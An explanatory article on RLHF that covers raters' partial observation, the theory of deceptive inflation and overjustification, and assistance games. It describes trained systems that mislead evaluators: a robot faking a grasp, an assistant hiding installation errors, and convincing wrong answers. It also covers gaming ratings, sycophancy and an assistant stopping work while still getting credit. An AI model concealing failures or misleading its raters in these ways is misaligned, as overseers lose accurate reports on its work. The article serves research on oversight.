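# Human raters in feedback training as both measuring instrument and part of the world

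## How a human rating becomes a training signal, and how it can mislead

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) trains AI systems on people's judgements of what the systems produce. Developers use it when they can recognise a good result, such as a helpful answer or a graceful backflip, but cannot write a rule that identifies one. The raters' judgements take the place of the score in a video game. Unlike a game score, a rating depends on what the rater saw and believed, and the system in training can affect both.

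In June 2017, researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind were training simulated robots by showing people pairs of short video clips and asking which clip came closer to the goal. OpenAI's announcement of the method, *Learning from human preferences* (2017), describes an early example of misleading ratings. A robot that was supposed to grasp items instead held its manipulator between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it. The raters saw a flat image, in which a hand in front of an object looks much like a hand around it. The researchers added thick white lines to the scene so that raters could judge depth.

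Training kept whatever movements won comparisons, and hovering in the right spot won them. OpenAI wrote of policies that "trick the evaluators" (a policy is the system in training, seen as a rule that turns situations into actions), but this could happen without any intent to deceive.

### From outputs to a reward

Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, set out the procedure in full. Three processes run side by side:

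1. The policy acts in its environment and produces stretches of behaviour.
2. A rater watches two clips of that behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and marks one as better, calls them equal, or declines to compare them.
3. A second neural network, the reward model, learns to predict the raters' choices from the comparisons so far.

Meanwhile, training adjusts the policy to maximise predicted reward, and the policy's new behaviour supplies new clips for the raters to compare. The raters were contractors who had read a one- or two-sentence description of the task. They averaged three to five seconds per comparison, and each experiment took between 30 minutes and five hours of their time.

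Training uses a reward model because people are too slow to judge everything the policy does. The backflip took about 900 judgements and less than an hour of a rater's time, but the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, far more than the rater could have watched in that time. So for nearly all of its training, the policy learns from a prediction of what a rater would choose.

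Language models go through much the same process. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on the subject, gives the steps as training a model that can follow a user's questions, collecting human preferences to fit a reward model, and then optimising the language model against that reward model. The last step usually carries a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model. Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, write the objective as

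maximise (average reward) − (1/β) × (distance from the starting model),

where the distance is a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ, and β sets how hard training pushes. The ideal solution is simple. It multiplies the starting model's probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's predicted reward, and rescales so that the probabilities add to one. Optimisation on this account is a reweighting towards whatever scores well. It adds no knowledge of what is good beyond what the reward model already holds.

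RLHF is now one part of a larger process. Lambert places it beside reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which an automatic check, such as a test that a program must pass, supplies the score. Some tasks therefore no longer need raters, but raters are still used for style and for what Lambert calls "subtle human preferences that are hard to quantify".

### The usual assumption about choices

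To get from comparisons to a number, developers need an assumption about how a rater's choice depends on the quality of the two outputs. The usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, from a 1952 paper on ranking by pairs:

P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(v(A) − v(B)), where σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e^(−t)).

Here v is the value of an output and σ is the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that turns any difference into a probability. If A and B have equal value, the rater picks A half the time. If A's value is higher by 1, the rater picks A about 73% of the time, and if it is higher by 2, about 88%. Chess ratings work the same way, with the gap between two players' ratings giving the odds of one beating the other.

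Fitting a reward model uses the formula in reverse, to infer scores from choices. If raters choose A over B 88% of the time, the model learns to score A about 2 points higher. Only the differences between scores affect the predicted choices, so adding the same constant to every score has no effect. Christiano and colleagues made one adjustment for human error. They assumed a 10% chance that the rater answers at random, because people make mistakes even when the choice is easy.

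Random rating errors are fairly harmless because they average out over many comparisons, but errors that lean one way remain. Shapira and colleagues study prompts in which the user has a false belief, and compare answers that agree with the belief to answers that correct it. They prove that if the choice model fits the raters, the learned reward is higher on average for agreeing answers exactly when the raters' log-odds of preferring them, averaged over such pairs, are positive. The proof assumes unlimited data, so collecting more comparisons from the same raters would not remove the bias. This bias seems common in practice. When Shapira and colleagues scored both kinds of answer with public reward models, agreeing answers got the higher average score on roughly 30–40% of prompts.

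Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, distinguish among the true reward (what the designers care about, such as whether a program is correct), the verdict of a person with limited time, and the automatic score that training uses. A policy can exploit the automatic score without misleading the person. One summarisation system, for example, produced barely readable summaries that scored well on an automatic metric. People notice this kind of failure as soon as they read the output, but when their own verdict departs from the true reward, reading the output fails to reveal the problem.

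### The chain from work to rating

The rater sees part of what the system does and forms a belief about what happened. They then rate the result they believe occurred by comparing it with what they want.

The Bradley-Terry formula skips most of this, because it treats the rater as responding to the value of the output itself. Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *When Your AIs Deceive You*, put the middle of the chain back. In their version the rater compares expected values:

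P(rater prefers A to B) = σ(E[v | what the rater saw of A] − E[v | what the rater saw of B]).

(This omits a constant for how strongly choices depend on the difference.) The expectation is over the rater's own beliefs, which may not match the facts. If a developer fits an ordinary reward model to these choices, the model learns how good the work looks to the rater.

A system can raise its rating by acting at any point on the chain. The intended way is to improve the work.

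The model can also change what the rater sees. Lang and colleagues imagine an assistant that installs software and sends the error messages to a place where the user will never find them. A rater who sees a log without errors can't tell whether nothing went wrong or the assistant hid the errors, and one who assumes nothing went wrong rewards any hiding. Raters often don't see all of the work even when nothing has been deliberately hidden. ChatGPT users, for example, can give a thumbs up to an answer without having seen the web pages the system read to write it.

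A system can influence what raters believe without hiding anything from them. In experiments by Wen and colleagues, raters had the whole source passage and three minutes to judge an answer about it. Some of the arguments that convinced them of wrong answers contained selective quotations or made-up evidence.

The last place where outputs can influence a rating is in what the rater wants. The standard picture rules this out because it assumes the rater's preferences are fixed before the rating starts. In *Position*, an argument about the quality of RLHF data, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) spell out its assumptions: the person has a preference, the task captures it, and combining many people's answers recovers the signal. They think these assumptions hold reasonably well when one output is clearly better. But decades of behavioural research suggest that on unfamiliar or value-laden questions,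 people often form a preference on the spot from whatever is salient. For example, they choose differently when the same odds are described as a "90% survival rate" or a "10% mortality rate". If a preference forms during the rating, the outputs being rated can influence it.

These points of action are less separate than they would look in a diagram. In the robot hand example, the camera showed exactly what was in front of it. One could say that the robot changed what the raters saw, by blocking the view, or what they believed, by taking a position they would misread.

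### One approval rate, two explanations

Suppose a system gives 100 answers and 60 are correct. Raters approve 90% of the correct answers and 40% of the wrong ones. The 40% is their false positive rate. After further training, approvals rise from 70 to 80. The table shows two ways this could happen.

| | Correct answers | Correct and approved | Wrong but approved | Total approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
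| Before | 60 | 54 | 16 | 70 |
| After: more answers are correct | 80 | 72 | 8 | 80 |
| After: wrong answers are more convincing | 60 | 54 | 26 | 80 |

In the last row the system is no better at its task, but raters approve 65% of its wrong answers instead of 40%. The approval rate rises by the same amount in both cases, so it can't distinguish them on its own. With c correct answers and a false positive rate of f, the number of approvals is 0.9c + f(100 − c), which is one equation with two unknowns. A mixture of the two changes, such as 70 correct answers and a false positive rate of about 57%, also gives 80 approvals.

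Like the onlooker, training can't distinguish an approved wrong answer from an approved correct one. It rewards both equally, so it will tend to strengthen whichever kind is easier to produce. On hard tasks that may well be the wrong kind, since it can take less skill to write a convincing answer than a correct one.

Separating the two requires another way to know which answers are correct. Wen and colleagues used reading questions whose answers several people had settled without a time limit. With one of their reward models, the false positive rate on those questions was 41.0% before RLHF and 65.1% after. But an independent answer key is often unavailable, and where a reliable one is easy to obtain, a developer could train on it directly and would need raters much less.

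### Paid annotators and users

"Human feedback" comes from two rather different groups. The first is paid annotators, who follow instructions on tasks chosen for them. Anthropic's June 2026 system card for Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 still lists crowd workers who help with preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing. Paid annotators usually have to answer. Ghafouri and colleagues point out that this is so even for something like a routine greeting, where there is hardly any reason to prefer one response to another.

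Raters' working conditions may matter too. In *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data*, Kopteva and Hlynianyi-Zhuk (2026) extend the sigmoid formula so that the value of an output also depends on the rater's state. If many annotators work under the same strain and it pushes their judgements the same way, averaging will not remove the effect. This is still a hypothesis, which they propose a plan to test. They note that most public evidence of strain comes from content moderation, with less from preference ranking.

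Users choose which messages to rate. In *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (2025), Han, Chen and colleagues trained a reward model on the heart reactions that people leave on messages from Meta's chatbot. They describe such feedback as binary, sparse and occasionally adversarial. About 0.1% of messages got a heart, and the training data counted every other message in the sample as a zero, so it didn't distinguish dislike from silence. Hearts clustered in personal writing, recommendations and conversations in which people bonded with the AI. People also often used them to say a friendly goodbye, and a message containing "bye" was twice as likely as average to get one. The reward model was poor at telling factual answers from non-factual ones, and it sometimes marked down appropriate refusals.

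Heart reactions measure something real, but correctness is a small part of it. Companies therefore combine several signals. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) lists correctness, helpfulness, safety and whether users like the answer among the factors in the company's rewards, and acknowledges that user feedback can favour more agreeable responses.

A user also has a stake in the conversation that an annotator lacks, because the user asked the question and may hold the belief that a good answer would correct. Shapira and colleagues conjecture, but have not tested, that RLHF produces more flattering systems when the person who wrote the prompt also rates the responses. If true, this would matter for Chatbot Arena, a public site and common source of preference data, where people submit their own prompts and pick the better of two models' outputs.

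Misleading annotators also has different consequences from misleading users. An annotator who wrongly approves a medical answer spoils a data point and probably soon forgets it, while a user who does the same may act on the answer. Users also return repeatedly, which gives a system far more opportunity to change what they believe and want than it has with an annotator who spends four seconds comparing two clips.

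### Persuasion that nobody minds

Changing a rater's mind is not wrong in itself. In the example above, raters reject 6 of the 60 correct answers, perhaps because the explanations are muddled. A system that explained those answers better could get all 6 approved. Approvals would rise from 70 to 76 purely because the raters' beliefs had changed, with the same number of correct answers, and the raters would be better judges as a result.

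Whether an influence on raters is misleading depends on how it changes their approval of correct and wrong answers. At the start, raters approve 90% of correct answers and 40% of wrong ones, a gap of 50 points. Clear explanation widens the gap to 60 points, while more convincing wrong answers shrink it to 25. A confident tone might raise both rates, say to 95% and 57.5%. This again produces 80 approvals, but the gap shrinks to 37.5 points, even though no answer contains a false statement. Judged by its effect on the raters, that confident tone is misleading. Lang and colleagues formally define a related concept, "deceptive inflation", in which a system scores better by making raters overestimate its results more than they would under the best policy.

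The test works only when the rater can be right or wrong about a fact, as with programs and reading questions. It doesn't help when the system has changed what the rater wants, because there is then no answer key to compare the new preference with.

The failure in the last row of the table could be a fault in the measurement, a change in the world, or both. A lit match held under a thermostat raises the reading while the room stays cold. The match has changed the world, but only in a spot nobody cares about, and everyone would call it tampering with the measurement. Ten extra approvals of wrong answers are a bad reading in the same sense, but they are also ten more false beliefs, and people's beliefs are among the things a good assistant is supposed to improve. The remedy for a fault in the measurement is a better instrument, like the white lines that let raters see depth. If the failure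 is a change in the world, developers would also have to decide which changes to a person's beliefs and wants a system may bring about at all.

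## Theory: training on ratings from people who see only part of the work

Lang and colleagues model a rater who has fixed values and reasons sensibly, but sees only part of what the system did. This sets aside other causes of misjudgment, such as haste, bias and lack of expertise. Their central theorem is that if training on this rater's choices produces a policy worse than the best one, that policy must make the rater overestimate the results more than the best policy would, underestimate them less, or both.

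### What happened and what the rater thinks happened

The model describes the world as a sequence of states, one for each time step, and a complete sequence is called a history, s. Each state has a reward, and the return G(s) is the sum of the rewards along the history. G represents everything the rater cares about, which can include how the system got its result as well as the result. The true value J(π) of a policy π is the average of G(s) over the histories the policy produces, weighted by their probability.

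The policy sees every state. The rater sees only an observation O(s), such as a log file, and different histories can leave the same log. From the log the rater forms a belief B(s′ | O(s)), which gives a probability to each history s′ that might lie behind it. The return the rater expects is

G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over all histories s′.

If a log fits two histories, one worth 10 and the other −2, and the rater thinks they are equally likely, then G_obs is 4 for both. Averaging G_obs over the histories a policy produces gives J_obs(π). So J_obs measures how good a policy's work looks to the rater, while J measures how good it is.

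The belief B can be any probability distribution. The rater may be a careful Bayesian, who updates on evidence by the rules of probability, or may be quite wrong about what an empty log means.

### Why training pursues how the work looks

As described earlier, the rater's choices follow the difference in expected return. Written as log-odds, this is

ln [P(s preferred to s′) / P(s′ preferred to s)] = k × (G_obs(s) − G_obs(s′)),

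where k sets how strongly choices follow the difference. A developer running ordinary RLHF assumes that the rater sees everything, and so treats the right-hand side as k × (G(s) − G(s′)). With enough comparisons, the reward model learns to match the left-hand side exactly. What it has then learned is G_obs plus a constant, and a policy trained against it maximises J_obs.

If the rater sees everything, G_obs equals G and the same procedure leads to the best policy. The developer can't tell from the choices alone whether the rater sees everything, because the reward model predicts them perfectly either way. Direct preference optimisation, a popular method that trains on comparisons without a separate reward model, has the same problem.

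This derivation requires deterministic observations, meaning that the same history always leaves the same log. If logs varied at random, the choice frequencies for a pair of histories would be a mixture of several sigmoids, and the log-odds of a mixture differ from the average of the log-odds. Deterministic logs can still be ambiguous, since many histories may leave the same log.

Asking the rater to choose differently will not always help. Lang and colleagues give an example with three actions. The best action usually produces a result that looks fine, but occasionally produces one that looks different. A mediocre action always produces the first result, and the third action always produces the second. If ratings favour the first result, the mediocre action wins because it always produces that result. If ratings favour the second, the third action wins for the same reason, so no way of scoring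 the two results puts the best action ahead.

### Overestimation and underestimation

For each history, the gap between appearance and reality takes one of two forms:

- overestimation error: E⁺(s) = max(0, G_obs(s) − G(s))
- underestimation error: E⁻(s) = max(0, G(s) − G_obs(s))

At least one of these is always zero, so E⁺ − E⁻ is just G_obs − G. Averaging over a policy's histories gives

J_obs(π) = J(π) + Ē⁺(π) − Ē⁻(π),

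where the bars mark averages. How good the work looks equals how good it is, plus the average overestimate, minus the average underestimate.

The earlier example of 100 answers fits this equation if a correct answer is worth 1, a wrong one is worth 0, and raters approve the answers they believe are correct. At the start, 60 answers were correct, and raters approved 16 wrong answers and rejected 6 correct ones, so the approval rate was 0.60 + 0.16 − 0.06 = 0.70. When the wrong answers became more convincing, the overestimate rose to 0.26 and the approval rate to 0.80, while J stayed at 0.60.

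A policy misleads the rater when it raises either the overestimation or the underestimation error, and informs them when it lowers either one. Training on J_obs favours only more overestimation and less underestimation. Lang and colleagues define a failure for each of these two changes, relative to a reference policy.

**Deceptive inflation** means that the policy has a higher average overestimation error than the reference and a higher J_obs.

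**Overjustification** means that the policy has both a lower average underestimation error and a lower J than the reference policy. The rater undervalues the policy's work less on average, but the work itself is worse.

In an interview with Filan (2024), *RLHF Problems with Scott Emmons*, co-author Scott Emmons explained both with childhood chores. A child who wants to go out and play can sweep the dirt under the couch, which makes the parents overestimate how clean the house is. Or the child can carry the broom through the living room on every trip, so that the parents, who are watching television there, notice the cleaning. The parents learn something true, but the cleaning takes longer and the child keeps walking in front of the screen.

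### The theorem and its proof

Assume deterministic observations. Let π_obs be a policy that maximises J_obs but not J, and let π* be a policy that maximises J but not J_obs. Then π_obs shows deceptive inflation, overjustification or both relative to π*.

The proof takes a few lines. By assumption, π_obs looks better than π* and is worse:

J_obs(π_obs) > J_obs(π*) and J(π_obs) < J(π*).

So the difference J_obs − J is larger for π_obs. That difference equals Ē⁺ − Ē⁻, which means that

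[Ē⁺(π_obs) − Ē⁺(π*)] + [Ē⁻(π*) − Ē⁻(π_obs)] > 0.

At least one bracket must be positive. If the first is positive, π_obs causes more overestimation and has the higher J_obs, which is deceptive inflation. If the second is positive, π_obs causes less underestimation and has the lower J, which is overjustification.

A sceptic could say that the theorem follows mostly from its definitions. If a policy looks better than another but is worse, the rater must have made errors, and the theorem divides those errors into two types. It doesn't predict how often training will go wrong or by how much. But the argument is very general. The proof needs determinism only to show that RLHF maximises J_obs. The rest holds for any two policies where one looks better but is worse, which is useful because real training rarely finds an exact optimum.

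The same algebra also gives a size. Li, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Agentic Deception via Evaluation-Side Partially Observable Games*, write the evaluation error of a policy as Δ = J_obs − J and restate the theorem as

Δ(π_obs) − Δ(π*) ≥ J(π*) − J(π_obs).

The rater's error must favour the trained policy over the best available one by at least the true value lost. So if a rater's average error is at most 1 point in either direction for every policy, training on that rater's choices can lose at most 2 points of true value. Better observation therefore limits the loss even when it is incomplete.

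Both failures are defined by comparison with π*, so they don't establish whether the rater overrates the trained policy in absolute terms. Suppose the best action is worth 10 but looks the same to the rater as a disaster worth −100, while a lesser action worth 6 looks the same as one worth 4. If the rater considers the two possibilities equally likely in each case, they value the first pair at −45 and the second at 5. Training therefore avoids the best action and may settle on the one worth 6, which the rater slightly underrates. Lang and colleagues construct cases like this, as well as reverse cases in which training finds the best policy and the rater overrates it.

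### Hiding a failed installation

The paper's appendix assigns point values to the example of the software assistant that can hide its error messages. The assistant first installs drivers for an Nvidia graphics chip, which earns 1 point. It can then stop, or try to install CUDA, the software that lets programs use the chip for general computing. Success adds 10 points, failure subtracts 5, and a hidden failure subtracts 5 + r, where r is how much the rater minds the concealment.

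The rater reads only the log. Successes appear there in any case. A hidden failure leaves a log that mentions the drivers and nothing else, which is also what the rater would see if the assistant had stopped after the drivers. Let h be the rater's suspicion, the probability they give to a hidden failure when they see such a log. The log then looks worth

1 − h(5 + r).

A visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4, and the rater knows it. Hiding a failure pays if the silent log looks better than that, which happens when

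h < 5 / (5 + r).

The table takes a 50% chance of success, r = 1 and a suspicion of 50%.

| Policy | True value (J) | How it looks (J_obs) | Overestimate | Underestimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after the drivers | 1 | −2 | 0 | 3 |
| Try CUDA, log errors | 3.5 | 3.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Try CUDA, hide errors | 3 | 4.5 | 1.5 | 0 |

Logging errors is the best policy, but hiding them looks a full point better to raters, so training selects the policy that hides them, which is an example of deceptive inflation. Training selects the honest policy when the raters' suspicion is above 5/6, or about 83%. At a suspicion of 90%, for example, hiding looks worth only 3.3.

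The threshold falls as r rises. With r = 5, a suspicion just above 50% is enough to prevent hiding, and with r = 45, just above 10% is enough. But the penalty works only if the rater suspects hiding, so a rater who never suspects it will reward it every time, however much they detest it.

The assistant's behaviour changes abruptly at the threshold. Two raters with suspicions of 83% and 84% would give almost the same ratings, but one would produce an assistant that always hides its errors and the other an assistant that never does. *The Policy Cliff* (2025) argues more generally that a misspecified reward can make the best policy change abruptly to a different style of behaviour. It cites as an example Wen and colleagues' finding that RLHF made wrong answers more convincing. The mechanism is plausible, but comparing models before and after training can't show that the change was abrupt.

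To check the formula, Lang and colleagues simulated a rater, trained a reward model on the rater's exact choice probabilities for all 28 pairs of histories, and computed the best policy for that reward model. They repeated this for different values of suspicion and r. The best policy switched between hiding and logging exactly where the formula predicts. This confirms that the formula holds for the standard training method, but it doesn't show how suspicious real people are.

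### When suspicion makes things worse

The honest result above depends on CUDA being worth trying. If the chance of success is below one in three, the best policy is to install the drivers and stop. With a 10% chance of success, a suspicion of 90% and r = 1, stopping is truly worth 1, but the silent log makes the rater suspect a hidden failure and value it at −4.4. Trying CUDA with errors logged is worth −2.5, and the rater values it correctly. Training therefore selects an assistant that attempts an installation that will probably fail, because a visible failure is the only way to show that it isn't hiding one. This is overjustification, and it lowers the true value of the assistant's behavior by 3.5 points.

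When stopping is the best policy, the rater's level of suspicion determines which wrong policy training selects, but no level, however low, leads training to select stopping. Trying CUDA with errors hidden looks better to the rater than stopping by p(10 + h(5 + r)), where p is the chance of success. This difference is positive whenever success is possible. If the attempt fails, it leaves the same log as stopping, and if it succeeds, the rater sees a welcome success.

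A second example adds a way for the assistant to prove its success to the rater. The assistant installs the programming language Python and may then install NumPy, a library for numerical work. By default the installer reports only errors, so a successful NumPy installation leaves no trace in the log. A verbose setting prints a long report that proves success, but the rater would rather not look at it, so using this setting lowers the reward by r.

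A quiet success is worth 5 and a failure −1, counting from when Python is in place. The result now depends on the rater's trust, which is the probability they give to a quiet success when the log doesn't mention NumPy. The table again uses a 50% chance of success and r = 1.

| Policy | True value | How it looks at 10% trust | How it looks at 90% trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop after Python | 0 | 0.5 | 4.5 |
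| Install NumPy, default log | 2 | −0.25 | 1.75 |
| Install NumPy, verbose log | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |

When the rater's trust is below 30%, training selects an assistant that does the job and proves it with a verbose log, although the verbosity loses the rater half a point. Above 30%, training selects an assistant that never tries to install NumPy but still gets most of the credit for doing so.

Training never chooses the default log, although it is the best policy. A successful installation with the default log leaves the same log as skipping the installation, and a failed one leaves a worse log, so this policy always looks worse than skipping. The simulations again agreed with the formula, except in four settings where the formula predicted that training would skip the installation but training chose the verbose log.

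With the trusting rater, stopping after Python is clearly deceptive inflation, but it also meets the definition of overjustification. It has a lower true value than the default policy and no underestimation error, while the default policy has a small one (0.25 at 90% trust). The assistant hasn't justified anything to anyone, but the labels depend on changes in average error, which don't always match the ordinary meaning of the words.

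### What the definitions count as deception

As with the robot hand, deceptive inflation requires no intent to deceive. Emmons told Filan that the authors deliberately defined it by its effect on people's beliefs and ratings.

Under this definition, the same behaviour can be deceptive towards one person but not another. Emmons imagined a robot that opens a refrigerator door in front of someone who strangely concludes that it has cleaned the whole house. It would be odd to accuse the robot of deception. He answered that the definition makes most sense for policies produced by optimisation. Opening a door once means little, but if opening doors reliably earns a thumbs up, training will select for it, and the false belief is then the reason for the behaviour.

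The definition of deception also depends on the reference policy. Without one, a robot that does nothing might count as deceptive because it could have informed its owner better by reading the phone book aloud. Counting only errors in the owner's estimate of the return excludes facts the owner doesn't care about, and using the best policy as the reference excludes comparisons with a robot that does nothing but teach. Filan objected that the best policy might still explain far more than any trainable system could, so an ordinary system could count as deceptive merely for explaining less. Emmons agreed that other references could be sensible. He and his coauthors had considered leaving the reference open, but decided that a poor choice could change the meaning of the definition too much.

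Emmons doubted that the theorem would hold for an arbitrary reference policy. The proof requires a reference that is truly better than the trained policy but looks worse, so it fails if the reference is actually worse. Any policy that meets both conditions will do, including one that a developer could realistically train.

Overjustification is also less clearly bad than its definition implies. Filan pointed out that someone who is worried about an AI system's mistakes or planning its next version might gladly trade some performance for more information about what it does. This objection doesn't apply in the formal model, because G covers everything the rater cares about and so would already include the value of being informed. In practice, the rater's stated preferences may well omit that value. A user who finds verbose logs annoying may still be better off with a system that writes them.

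### What the model leaves out

The rater in this model is idealised and computes expected returns over complete histories, which nobody does for a complex environment. Lang and colleagues consider this assumption optimistic and expect the problems to be at least as bad with real people.

Like the standard picture of RLHF, the model keeps the rater's values fixed. It has only one rater, who has no moods and no memory of earlier ratings.

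A more serious omission for chatbots is that the model doesn't let observations depend directly on what the system does or says, only on the state of the world. Lang and colleagues mention an AI system that manages someone's savings and assures them that the balance is rising while it falls. Such a system can produce evidence as well as hide it. One could treat its messages as part of the state, but B would then have to specify what the rater concludes from every possible message. Li and colleagues similarly object that beliefs specified by hand do not carry over to open-ended conversation.

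The model barely accounts for harm that comes later, and *RLHS* (2025) criticises it for confining a user's interests to the interaction itself. In the CUDA example, a user who wrongly believes that nothing failed might spend a day on work that depends on the missing software. The model represents all of this by the single number r. Mathematically, histories could extend for another week, but a rater who gives a thumbs up at the end of the session would have to guess what will happen in that week.

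The model also assumes that the rater doesn't know exactly which policy produced the log. If the rater knew the policy and reasoned perfectly about it, their beliefs, averaged over all the logs it produces, would match how often each history occurs. J_obs would then equal J, and misleading the rater would gain nothing on average. In the CUDA example, a rater who knew that the assistant always tries the installation and hides its errors would read every silent log as a failure and, with r = 1, value it at −5. Half the logs show a success worth 11, so the rater would value the policy at (11 − 5)/2 = 3, which is its true value. Lang and colleagues call this case unrealistic. The policy changes throughout training, and a rater could hardly be expected to know it exactly at each step.

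Even that rater would not be right about every piece of work. *The Compliance Gap* (2026) compares RLHF to Bayesian persuasion, a model from economics in which a sender chooses what kind of evidence a perfectly rational receiver sees. The receiver can't recover what the evidence leaves out, however well they reason.

Ratings can reward false reports even when the rater's beliefs are right on average. Suppose 30% of an assistant's jobs succeed, and a rater gives a thumbs up whenever success seems at least 50% likely. An assistant that reports every outcome truthfully gets a 30% approval rate. Another reports success for all 30 successes in 100 jobs and for 30 of the 70 failures. A rater who knows this policy exactly will think each reported success is 50% likely to be real, and so approve 60 jobs. The known-policy result of Lang and colleagues avoids this problem because training recovers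 the rater's expected return from the exact strength of their preferences, which a thumbs up with a cut-off doesn't show.

### Later extensions

*Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026), a later paper, attributes the problem to the amount of feedback rather than to what the rater can see. It models quality as having many dimensions, only some of which an evaluation covers. It rejects the objection that one reward model could judge everything at once, on the grounds that a single overall score carries only one dimension of feedback and so loses the most information. The analysis by Lang and colleagues suggests that this claim is too strong. A rater who saw everything would also supply, in effect, one number per history, and that number would be enough to find the best policy, so a single score does harm only if it is the wrong one. The 2026 paper also predicts that quality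 will fall further on unevaluated dimensions as a model gets more tools. This prediction fits either view, since each new tool also gives the model more to do out of the rater's sight.

In *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026) study how trained question-answering systems behave in new situations. Some of the questions are about things the evaluator cannot observe. An honest system reports what it believes most likely, while an "evaluation simulator" reports whatever the evaluator would judge to be true. The results concern systems that act optimally, by the standard used in training, under every change of circumstances.

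If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that follow a learnable pattern, every such system is an evaluation simulator. This is close to the claim that RLHF maximises J_obs, because copying the mistakes scores higher than avoiding them. Their other result, which has no counterpart in Lang and colleagues' theorem, is that training may still produce the simulator even if the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some in other circumstances.

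A system might learn to predict whether code is correct using labels from an engineer who gets every training example right. Predicting correctness and predicting the engineer's verdict then earn the same reward, and the two predictions differ only later, on code with flaws too subtle for the engineer to find. So even though J_obs equals J throughout training, the system can still end up pursuing what looks correct to the engineer instead of what is correct.

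The proof shows only that this may happen, because it assumes a training method that favours none of the systems that do equally well in training. Actual methods are unlikely to be so neutral. They might favour honest answers if these are simpler to learn, or the simulator if the engineer's habits are simpler. Friedl and colleagues also assume that the system and its developers describe the world with the same variables, so they don't address what an honest answer would be if the variables differed.

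*Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight* (2025) traces the reward model's mistake to ordinary RLHF's implicit assumption that the rater's beliefs match what actually happened. Because that assumption is false, RLHF infers G_obs instead of the true return. This suggests giving the reward model a better account of what the rater believed, although Lang and colleagues found that even a perfect account can leave the true return ambiguous. If two histories leave the same log and the rater thinks they are equally likely, the rater's choices depend only on the average of the two returns, so the reward model may be unable to distinguish returns of 10 and −2 from returns of 4 and 4.

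## Theory: assistants that can change what a person sees or wants

In Lang and colleagues' model, the rater reads a log and gives a verdict, and nothing else depends on what the rater believes. People who use an AI assistant also act on what it shows them, and what they want may change as they use it. Two further models each add one of these possibilities.

Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2025) ask in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* whether an assistant that fully shares a person's goals would ever keep information from them. They use an assistance game, a model in which the person and the assistant receive the same reward. Only the person knows their preferences, so the assistant has to infer them from what the person does. Each may also see things the other doesn't. The reward depends on the actual outcome, whatever the person believes about it, so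 this assistant gains nothing by merely looking good.

### An assistant that reveals its errors

One of their examples reverses the case of the hidden installation errors. An assistant tries to install CUDA on a remote machine where logging is off. It can switch logging on first or leave it off, and the installation succeeds half the time either way. The person then decides whether to run an experiment, which gains 1 point if the installation worked and loses 2 if it failed. Not running it scores 0.

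Without a log, running the experiment scores 0.5 × 1 − 0.5 × 2 = −0.5 on average, so the person should skip it and score 0. With a log, they run it only after a success, which scores 0.5 on average. The best assistant therefore switches logging on and reveals its failures. In Lang and colleagues' example, hiding failures raised the assistant's score because the score was the rater's verdict on the log. Here the score depends on what the person does after reading the log, and they make worse choices when failures are hidden.

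Emmons and colleagues prove that if the assistant knows nothing the person doesn't, there is always a best solution in which it hides nothing. If the assistant hides information in some best solution, it could reveal that information instead, and the person could respond exactly as they would have without it. The score would stay the same, so the solution without hiding is also a best one.

### Editing a list to pass on a message

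An action interferes with observations if the assistant could have taken another action that had the same effects on the world and the same immediate reward but gave the person a more informative observation. One observation is more informative than another if you could produce the second from the first without knowing the true state of the world, but not the reverse. For example, you can make a blurred copy from a sharp photograph but can't recover the sharp photograph from the blurred copy. Requiring equal effects excludes cases where the assistant gives up some information to get a better result.

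When the assistant knows something the person doesn't, the best solution may require interfering with what the person sees. Suppose someone asks for a list of the CUDA versions they can install. Ten versions exist, and the list shows which are available. Only some of the available versions work with the other software on the machine, and only the assistant can see which. The assistant can't send a message, but it can remove versions from the list. The person then installs one version from the list, scoring 1 if it works and 0 if it doesn't.

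If six versions are available and two work, a person who picks at random succeeds one time in three. If the assistant removes the four that don't work, the person succeeds every time. The assistant has 2¹⁰ = 1,024 ways to edit the list, and all of them except leaving it alone count as interference. But no best solution includes leaving it alone, because the assistant can only show the person which versions work by editing the list.

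This seems to contradict a standard result in decision theory, that extra information never makes a rational person's choices worse. Emmons and colleagues resolve the conflict by looking at the whole policy instead of single actions. A person who sees one shortened list and doesn't know why it is short has lost information. But if they know that the assistant removes exactly the versions that won't work, they can learn from the short list which versions will. The full list shows what is available, the short one shows which versions work, and neither can be derived from the other. So the policy of filtering doesn't interfere with observations, although the individual deletions do.

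They prove that every assistance game has at least one best solution with no interference at the level of the whole policy. The policy-level definition also covers failures to act. If an assistant knows that a door is locked, trying the handle in front of the person would show them that it is. Not trying the handle has the same effect on the door but leaves the person less informed, so it counts as interference.

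All this depends on the person knowing the assistant's policy. Their beliefs are then right on average, like those of the rater who knows exactly which policy produced the log, although interference may leave the person less certain. This is why Emmons and colleagues call it "interference" and not "deception". A real user may well not know about the filter. They would still install a working version but would wrongly conclude that the missing versions were unavailable.

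If the assistant could tell the person which versions work, it wouldn't need to edit the list. Emmons and colleagues prove that an unlimited, free message channel always removes this reason to interfere. But real messages take time to read, and people may misunderstand them.

### Misleading someone to learn what they want

An assistant may also interfere because it needs to learn something the person knows. In another example, a person chooses between two computers for a job. Each is built around either a graphics chip (GPU) or an ordinary processor (CPU), and the processors come from Intel or AMD. The person cares a lot about GPU versus CPU and a little about Intel versus AMD, but the assistant knows neither preference. Later it must choose between a GPU machine and a CPU machine for the person.

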